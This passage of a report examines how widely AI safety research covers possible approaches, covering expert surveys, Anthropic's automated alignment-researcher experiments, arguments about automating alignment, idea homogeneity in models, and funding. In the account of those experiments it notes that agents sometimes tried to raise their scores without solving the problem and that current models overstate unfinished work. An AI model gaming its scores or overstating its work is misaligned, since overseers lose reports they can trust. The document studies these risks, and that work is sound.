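If the personal error is 1 point and the shared error is 0.5, the average of four ratings has a typical error of about 0.71 points. With 125 raters it is still about 0.51, because adding raters does not reduce the shared error. Nobody has measured the shared error in AI safety, but AE Studio's respondents gave some reason to worry about it when they described the community, in written answers, as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers.

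Experts may also overrate their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that 52 of their 53 respondents gave at least one direction a score of 4 or more for both importance and tractability, and took this as a strong sign that useful projects are available. But respondents mostly rated areas they had expertise in, and researchers tend to choose subjects they think are important and can make progress on. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own work.

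The researchers with the most reason to favour an approach often know the most about its failures, so it would be a mistake to discount their views for that reason alone. An interpretability researcher may have watched several methods fail on large models before anyone wrote up the one that worked. A company employee may know that a team has been working for a year on an apparently neglected approach. An outsider who counts papers would miss both the failed methods and the team's work.

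Neither survey asked people directly about ideas they had tried and abandoned. The open questions covered neglected work, obstacles, missing topics and ways to measure progress. Interviews give researchers more room to describe abandoned ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on conversations with 17 AI safety researchers, but it warns against treating the results as a vote. Not every topic came up in every interview, so if five people mentioned a view, the other twelve did not necessarily reject it.

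A better survey would ask researchers for ideas before showing them a list of approaches, so that the list didn't limit their answers. It would then ask which approaches they had tried, how far they got and why they stopped. Anonymity would make it easier to admit a failure, though confidentiality agreements would still keep some company researchers from answering. A funder would learn more about an approach from three researchers who independently report the same failure than from a hundred ratings of how promising it sounds.

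## Experiments with AI systems that search for alignment methods

Human researchers rarely write up the ideas they tried and dropped, and a survey captures only what they remember and are free to share. Automated researchers (AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction) leave a fuller record because their software logs failures as well as successes. An assessor can use these logs to sort every method into a family and measure how broad the search was. Anthropic published two such experiments on alignment problems, in April and August 2026.

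### Nine agents on one problem

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model makes many mistakes, and a good method gets the strong model to outperform it instead of copying those mistakes.

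The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct answers. With a teacher at 60 per cent accuracy, a student at 75 per cent and a ceiling of 80 per cent, the score is 0.75.

The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the two people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent their own and submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. It is unknown what people would have found with the same freedom and 800 hours.

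A comparison between two teams of agents is more relevant to coverage. On one team, each of the nine agents got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The other team's agents got no direction. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, then tracked how widely the agents were spread across those families using Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the agents are working in the same family.

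Without starting directions, entropy soon collapsed as the agents converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with different directions kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team still scored almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

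Each condition had only one team, whose members shared a forum, so the result is closer to a comparison of two runs than of eighteen independent agents. But the ideas also bunched around self-training in earlier trials, when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the bunching but did not remove it. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents that had to start from the pool did much worse than agents that began with a vague direction and chose ideas as results came in.

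The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They also produced a few ideas that Wen and colleagues call alien. One of these, which scored 0.75, keeps only the training examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. If experts often misjudge directions in this way, surveys of their opinions will underrate some approaches that work.

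Recorded failures also need careful interpretation. Methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed, and Wen and colleagues think this was because the models were small. An assessor who read only the log would count those methods as tried and rejected, although they might work on larger models.

Success did not always carry over to new tasks or models either. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers but 0.47 on checking computer code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that scored 0.78 by estimating where the weak teacher tends to be wrong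 and correcting its labels. The method behind the 0.97 score may therefore never have been tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the production model's judgements was too crude, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, power-seeking, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training) and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor.

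A method's score was based on what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed, combined over three to five tests. A method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on larger models. Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

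Across all the runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods, but for most failures they relied heavily on one way of training. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods extended a 2023 paper by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature. Each run began with a survey of published work that all five agents could read, so automated researchers may concentrate on the same method as the field they survey. But on jailbreaks, and on models that conceal their uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation partway through because it was working better.

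Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families. Evenness fell slightly over the runs but stayed near 0.5. With eight families, an evenness of 0.5 is 1.5 bits of entropy, about the same as for three equally common families.

On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But evenness was only slightly higher early on, and most searches make their easiest gains first, so the timing is weak evidence that variety produced the gains.

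They also report that breadth did not correlate with performance, because evenness stayed roughly flat while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence too, since the best score so far can only rise or stay level, however broad the search. A better test would compare many runs that differ in breadth, and two of the study's smaller experiments come closer to that.

One of the experiments dealt with jailbreaks. In some teams, each of the five agents received a different idea from a human researcher. In others, all five received the same idea or none at all. There were seven runs of each kind. Different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits of entropy out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits. Their scores were too close to show which kind did best.

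This seems to conflict with the April result, in which different starting directions helped. The August experiment had more runs, but it used a different problem and started agents from specific proposals instead of vague directions. The agents could also drop their assigned idea, and a shared leaderboard showed them what was working for the others. Sharing may itself have made their approaches more alike, though it also had benefits. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. That was a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

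The other experiment restricted the methods that agents could try on sycophancy. When they could only train a model to copy example answers, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, even though they could choose any examples. Without this restriction, the best method closed 26.4 per cent. The restricted team proposed more methods than any other team but still finished last, so trying more methods did not make up for being limited to a less effective kind. Even the unrestricted team left almost three-quarters of the gap open, which makes it hard to argue that its narrow search had found every method worth finding.

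### Asking for novelty

In two further runs, Chen and colleagues forced the agents to try less obvious methods. A language model searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100, and the agents could train only those that scored above 60. This raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. Human researchers' ideas for the same failures scored 36 and 41, so without the filter the agents' winning methods were about as conventional as the human ideas.

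The unusual methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the tests the agents were trying to improve on. An independent audit, in which another model invented new situations to provoke the misbehaviour, gave mixed results. The unusual method was much safer than the ordinary one on power-seeking, but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes ideas that a judge rates as new from ideas that are both new and true. The filter in these experiments selected for the judge's rating, and only the audit gave some indication of whether the ideas worked.

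### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had written about at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

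The agents learned from each attempt before making the next, while the people submitted a written proposal they could not revise. For each failure, the agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck will have raised it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, but a sound idea could score zero because of one badly chosen setting. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and people.

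Starting from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core method of training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. Their agreement is weak evidence that the list of good methods is nearly complete. The two searches may have reached the same method because few good ones exist, but the proposals also cite some of the same papers, which could explain the overlap.

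In a final test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt on a production model, but the agents could change only the training data, so the test is weak evidence of how widely they would search for methods.

### Why automating alignment may be harder

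In May 2026, between the two studies, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute set out a case against expecting too much from this kind of work. The argument in Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Before people rely on a new AI system, they need an estimate of the chance that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
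2. Producing it involves judgements that have no clear marking scheme and that people tend to get wrong in systematic ways. Researchers can't safely let a powerful system loose to see what it does, so they must judge how much they can learn from tests on safer stand-ins. They must also combine many results that may share a flaw.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents carry it out.
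4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people can see and leaves the ones they can't. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake or use arguments that people cannot follow, and they will produce more work than people can check. Because they share their training, they will tend to be wrong together.
5. Other sciences correct such errors over time, by acting on an idea and seeing it fail. In alignment, the failure that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous system.
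6. Agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time. More training on human ratings won't achieve that, because the ratings are flawed. The alternatives are to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or to use scalable oversight, and both have unsolved problems.

The argument does not assume that the agents are sabotaging the research.

Shared flaws can make it much more likely that many papers are all wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, the chance is at least one in twenty.

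The fourth step is the least certain because it is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues give examples of current models overstating unfinished work but acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. Nobody has measured whether agents' errors in alignment research are harder to find than human researchers' errors.

Chen and colleagues cite the argument but say it doesn't apply to their work, because fixed tests decided whether a method succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues would still ask who decided that the tests measured the right thing. One result from the August study supports their concern. A team that worked on a single test of prompt injection closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. On two related tests the team had never seen, the same method closed 2 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 12 per cent.

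Wen and colleagues' more ambitious answer is that if agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use it to train agents for tasks that people can't grade reliably. Bowkis and colleagues object to plans like this, arguing that nobody can check whether a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can judge the results. The two Anthropic studies can't settle this dispute because both used only problems that a computer could score.

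In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues say that steering a whole body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, is also hard to supervise. If they are right, people who handed this work to agents would still have to judge its coverage, and would have far more research to assess.

### Repetition in machine-generated ideas

Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with the same training will make the same mistakes. Such agents may also have the same ideas, in which case a thousand copies would add much less breadth than a thousand people.

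In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tested this on 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models and asked each for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4 mini, then labelled every idea, human or machine, by the kind of gap that motivated it and the kind of method it proposed, with seven categories for each. The table shows how evenly ideas from the human papers and from five of the models were spread across these categories.

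| Source of the ideas | Evenness of motivations | Evenness of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.642 | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.550 | 0.735 |

Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas, depending on the model, were motivated by connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. In both families where the models' names give their sizes, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the larger model had a slightly narrower range of motivations than the smaller one.

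The setup probably exaggerates the difference between the models' ideas and the human ones. Each model was instructed to look for gaps across the papers it was given, which encourages ideas that combine those papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams, so the study compares one model with a whole research community. That is the right comparison for anyone planning to replace the community with copies of one model, but it doesn't show that a model has a narrower range than a typical researcher.

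Smaller or less direct studies found similar results. In the pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a Claude Haiku model suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and ideas recurred even in this small set. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five sets of product ideas and other everyday ideas and finds the machine-generated ones less varied, though they came from the much older GPT-3 and GPT-4.

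Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 language models and reports that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81 per cent of answer pairs from a single model had a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical. The questions were general ones, not research problems. The figures are also best treated as provisional, since *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence for such similarity.

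Some of the narrowness comes from how the agents are run. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. Each run settled into one of five distinct groups of solutions and mostly stayed in it, and final scores ranged from 68 to 100. One run would therefore have been a poor guide to what the agent could find.

Cai and colleagues then interrupted each run at intervals, started four copies of the agent from the work so far with the earlier conversation erased, and continued with whichever copy did best. Over 13 research and engineering tasks, this method scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.47 for a single long run with the same computing budget. Taking the best of four separate shorter runs gave an average of 0.54. In a smaller comparison, copying the agent and erasing the conversation each helped alone, but doing both helped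 most.

Erasing the conversation is unlikely to be enough to keep agents from converging in alignment research. The agents in the August study began every attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on what they had tried, and they still converged. They also shared a literature survey and a leaderboard, which remained in place across sessions.

### Problems without a score

All these experiments measure how broadly agents search for solutions to a problem someone has already defined. In the two alignment studies, the problem also came with a score, so neither study shows whether agents can discover a problem nobody has noticed. Anthropic says it chose a task "unusually well-suited to automation" because the task had one objective measure of success.

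These experiments also measure breadth within only one part of the field. Every method in the August study changed how a model is trained or run, so a map of the whole field would class almost all 1,601 as training methods. An agent that moved from one training method to another would raise the entropy in the study's records even if it never tried theory or safety by construction.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because agents can't learn to avoid a failure without a test for it. They suggest training a model to predict new failures. Researchers would give it only what people knew about one generation of AI systems, then compare its predictions with the failures that appeared in the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data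 ends.

Such tests would come closer to measuring whether an agent can discover new problems. But a prediction would count as correct only if people had since noticed the failure, so an agent would get no credit for identifying a danger that everyone else had missed.

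## How money, people and compute limit coverage

The field can pursue only as many approaches as it can fund, staff and run on suitable computers, however many ideas people and automated researchers produce. A funder with a fixed budget must choose between giving a little to many approaches and giving a lot to a few. Philosophers of science have modelled a similar choice for scientific communities.

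### Why a field should split its effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the photographs give any single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. If only model-building would have found the structure, the whole community fails, even though each chemist chose sensibly.

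In Kitcher's mathematical version, N people choose between two methods. With unlimited workers, the methods would succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

so the first few people add the most. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number of people to put on the first method is then

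n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 people, k is 0.05, and the two methods have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Under the formula, 55 people should use the better method and 45 the other, which gives a 74 per cent chance of success. If all 100 used the better method, the chance would be 50 per cent. If the field had only ten people, they should all use the better method.

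Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people has joined. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its full potential, the community should split. If each needs the whole workforce or more, everyone should join the better one. In this model, concentrating on one method therefore makes more sense when a field is small or its methods need many people.

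Ambitious researchers can divide themselves well between two methods without a planner. If everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of a prize, some researchers will leave the crowded method for the other one. In the example, they would settle at 66 and 34, with a 73 per cent chance of success. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group. In AI safety, a funder who pays for an entire team can do the same.

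Kitcher assumes that only one approach can succeed and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Both assumptions fit AI safety badly, because more than one safety approach might succeed and a developer may be unable to tell a safe system from one that only looks safe.

### Simulated researchers

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success in advance. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated researchers who have to find out by exploring. Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, flat except for two hills. Each square represents an approach to the same research topic, and its height represents the importance of what a researcher would learn there.

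The simulation had three kinds of researcher. Controls ignored everyone else and tried to climb. Followers preferred squares others had already visited, and mavericks avoided those squares. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but the median successful run took 2,553 rounds. Ten mavericks found both in 99 per cent of runs, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both.

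A group of 400 followers explored 17 per cent of the squares on the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Research cost nothing in the simulation, but they thought mavericks would be more expensive than followers in practice, so the best community would probably have many followers and a few mavericks.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the code. Followers should have moved to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the program also let them move to one of equal height. As a result, most followers on the plain stepped back and forth between two squares forever. Controls on the plain stood still 98 per cent of the time. Researchers who wandered the plain at random found both peaks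 in an average of 249 rounds, while the controls took 6,075.

With the mistake corrected, 100 followers on their own explored 23 per cent of the hills. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks, the followers' share fell to 21 per cent. The whole group still discovered more, but only because of the mavericks' own discoveries. On more rugged landscapes, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, which researchers may have no way of recognising.

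*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) defends the general idea but argues that earlier modelling choices were implausible. It presents another landscape on which a mixture of explorers and followers can help. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports replicating the original results in another programming language, but finds that small changes to the researchers' rules can greatly change the outcome. Funders therefore can't use these simulations to set a target ratio of mavericks to followers. The simulations also leave out the cost of trying an approach, and including it can reverse the result.

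### Ten long shots or one favourite

In an invented example, a funder can spend its whole budget either on one favourite approach with a 20 per cent chance of working, or on ten long shots with a 5 per cent chance each. If the long shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent, twice the favourite's chance. But if each long shot needs half the budget, the funder can afford only two, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The long shots beat the favourite only if the budget covers at least five of them.

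The calculation also changes if the approaches can fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten depend on one assumption, for example that researchers can read a model's goals from its internal activity. The table keeps each approach's overall chance at 5 per cent and varies how much depends on the assumption.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each approach's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of the ten works |
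|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

By the third row, the ten long shots are slightly worse than the single favourite. In the last row, they are worth no more than one long shot. To benefit from variety, a funder therefore needs approaches that would fail for different reasons. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, many agendas that look different would fail for the same reason, so they belong near the bottom of the table.

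The funder also has to recognise the approach that works. Suppose a test passes every approach that works and wrongly passes one in ten of those that don't. If a favourite starts with a 20 per cent chance of working, passing the test raises that to 71 per cent. A long shot that starts at 5 per cent rises to only 34 per cent, because most long shots don't work and the test wrongly passes some of them. A funder who backs many long shots therefore needs better tests than one who backs a favourite.

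### What the field spends

No public figure gives total spending on technical AI safety alone. The nearest recent figures come from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training people and starting organisations. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone. Some of this money will be paid out over several years.

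Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), which uses a language model to compare claims with their sources, confirms that a forum post using a narrower definition counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants from the same funder in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68 per cent of that. The post may not have covered the whole year, but much of the difference from the $168 million figure probably comes from what each figure includes.

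Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026, has estimates for 13 funders. The estimates cover AI safety broadly, including governance and policy, and many are best guesses. The staff column counts people who work on AI safety grants, and the last column shows which funders accept general applications.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff | General applications |
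|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 1 | No |
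| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | $10m | 2 | Yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 1 | Yes |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The totals leave out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

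### How many people work on each agenda

Headcounts are rougher than the spending figures because nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. Arb's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates the number of full-time staff on each agenda. Its estimates are more than 500 for iterative alignment, the review's name for the everyday adjustment of models, and 15 for AE Studio's work on neglected approaches.

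Adding up the estimates for every agenda would not give a reliable total, because one person may work on several agendas. Many of the 500 people in iterative alignment are also improving products and might not call themselves safety researchers. Comparing staff numbers is still useful, because iterative alignment looks small if we count only the outputs in the catalogue, yet it has more than 30 times as many people as AE Studio's neglected approaches agenda. If a tenth of them moved to that agenda, its staff would more than quadruple.

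### What funders ask for

A call for proposals can direct money to a gap that researchers would otherwise ignore, but it also favours ideas that fit the funder's list. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). An even split of the $40 million would have given each area about $1.9 million. Experts in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's survey judged what an extra $10 million could do for one area, so even the areas they rated highest might make much less progress with $1.9 million.

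Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research, chose 27 projects for its $10 million AI safety programme in 2025. In 2026 it ran three funding calls, on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. The multi-agent call, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project. It addresses a plausible gap, since Silva's six-year count included only 19 papers on multi-agent safety, while interpretability was already the largest category. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences had not announced the winners of any of the three calls by 1 November.

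The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million in funding. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so companies that build AI systems are helping to pay for outside research on how to align them.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest new donor of 2026. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to technical AI safety. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, most of the growth in funding comes from established donors, as the July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million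 over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports people at any career stage rather than set projects.

Although the largest funders give away far more than before, small applicants are still unlikely to get funding. The website grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money went to only 33 projects. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, a problem with only six agendas in the Arb catalogue. In the fund's first round, eight of more than 100 applicants shared $132,000. A shortage of money therefore still limits coverage by small projects.

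### Limits that money alone does not lift

The 13 funders in Manifund's table have about 140 staff to allocate an expected $1.85 billion, or roughly $13 million per staff member. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people who work on AI resilience. A grantmaker with that much to give away has good reason to prefer one grant of $20 million to a hundred grants of $200,000, because each application takes time to read. Rapid growth in funding can therefore favour large, established organisations over untested ideas.

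Small grants can be quick. Applicants for the smallest grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, spend about 15 minutes on the form and wait an average of five days for a decision. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, made a single grant of $160 million in July to an organisation called Resolution.

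A grant can pay a newcomer's salary within weeks, but learning to do good research usually takes longer and goes better with an experienced mentor. The need for mentors probably hurts neglected approaches most. A newcomer to interpretability can look for a mentor among hundreds of people, while only two people may understand an unusual theoretical idea well. If a funder pays for more newcomers without paying experienced researchers to supervise them, many will join the agendas that already have the most mentors, and the field will grow without covering many more approaches.

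Outside researchers also depend on AI companies for access to the most capable models. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, but only the company that owns it can retrain it or let others examine its internal activity. Most outsiders use smaller models that they can download, and success on those may not carry over to the most capable ones. In Anthropic's April study, a method that worked well on small models produced no clear gain on a production model. Even a well-funded university group could not have run the test on the production model without Anthropic's cooperation.

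Compute, meaning time on powerful processors, is easier to buy or donate, but donations can come with conditions. In October 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA promised compute that it valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project pool. It will help people in Britain who run large experiments on agents, but do little for a mathematical theorist elsewhere. Automated researchers could ease the shortage of people, but they would increase the demand for compute.

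### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total in the table and 54 per cent of the total expected for 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they gave more than $200 million in 2025 across all the causes it supports.

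AI safety has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons. A research group with several supporters may still rely on the same few donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research non-profit's main supporters.

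Some funders also rely on the same people to assess applications. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. When the same people advise several funders, an approach they misjudge can lose support from all of those funders.

An approach can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to its merits. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, citing public statements by him that it found objectionable. Soares had singled out Wentworth's work on natural abstractions as an attempt on the hardest problem. An approach that depends mainly on one person and a few donors can suddenly lose much of its support.

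People with unusual ideas may also struggle to reach a funder. The six funders in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, which is 8 per cent of the total. The larger funders mostly find projects through their own research or issue calls on chosen subjects. Coefficient Giving has made reaching a funder somewhat easier with Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to start AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. But someone who wants six months to develop an unusual idea may not want to found an organisation.

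### Many small bets or a few large ones

AE Studio argues for trying many neglected approaches. It says on its website that current methods shape how a model behaves without aligning the model underneath, so people can jailbreak new models within hours of release. It expects such failures to get worse as models become more capable and keep learning after release. Because further training could remove a safety feature that hurts performance, AE Studio looks for methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which developers would have a reason to keep. Since nobody knows which ideas will work, its researchers build quick prototypes of overlooked ones.

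AE Studio pays for its work on self-other overlap and gradient routing with income from its software business, so it can pursue ideas that the main funders would reject. Self-other overlap trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making it less likely to deceive people. Gradient routing confines what a model learns about a subject to a chosen part of its network.

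The argument for variety is stronger than the argument for methods that also improve performance. Such a method would survive further training only if its safety benefit were inseparable from the performance gain, since developers could otherwise keep the gain and lose the benefit. Companies also already have reason to seek anything that improves their products, so charitable money may add more to approaches with no commercial value. A method that makes models more capable could also bring forward the dangers it is meant to prevent.

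One argument for concentrating resources is that some research is expensive. The security programmes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended would cost more than $10 million. Dividing that money among 50 small projects might leave every problem unsolved, as happens in Kitcher's model when too few people work on any one approach. A developer also needs finished methods that work on its own systems, and these take far more effort than a promising prototype.

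Familiar methods have also produced results, as in Anthropic's August study. But that study covered only failures that public tests already measured, so it is much better evidence for concentrating on known problems than for neglecting approaches to problems nobody can yet measure.

The choice depends largely on the cost of finding out whether an approach deserves more money. In the invented example, suppose again that each long shot needs half the budget, but that a first test costs only a twentieth of it. The funder could spend half the budget on testing all ten, then put the other half into one that passes. If every approach that works passes the test, along with one in ten of those that don't, the funder has about a 27 per cent chance of ending up with a working approach, compared with 20 per cent for the favourite and 10 per cent for two untested long shots.

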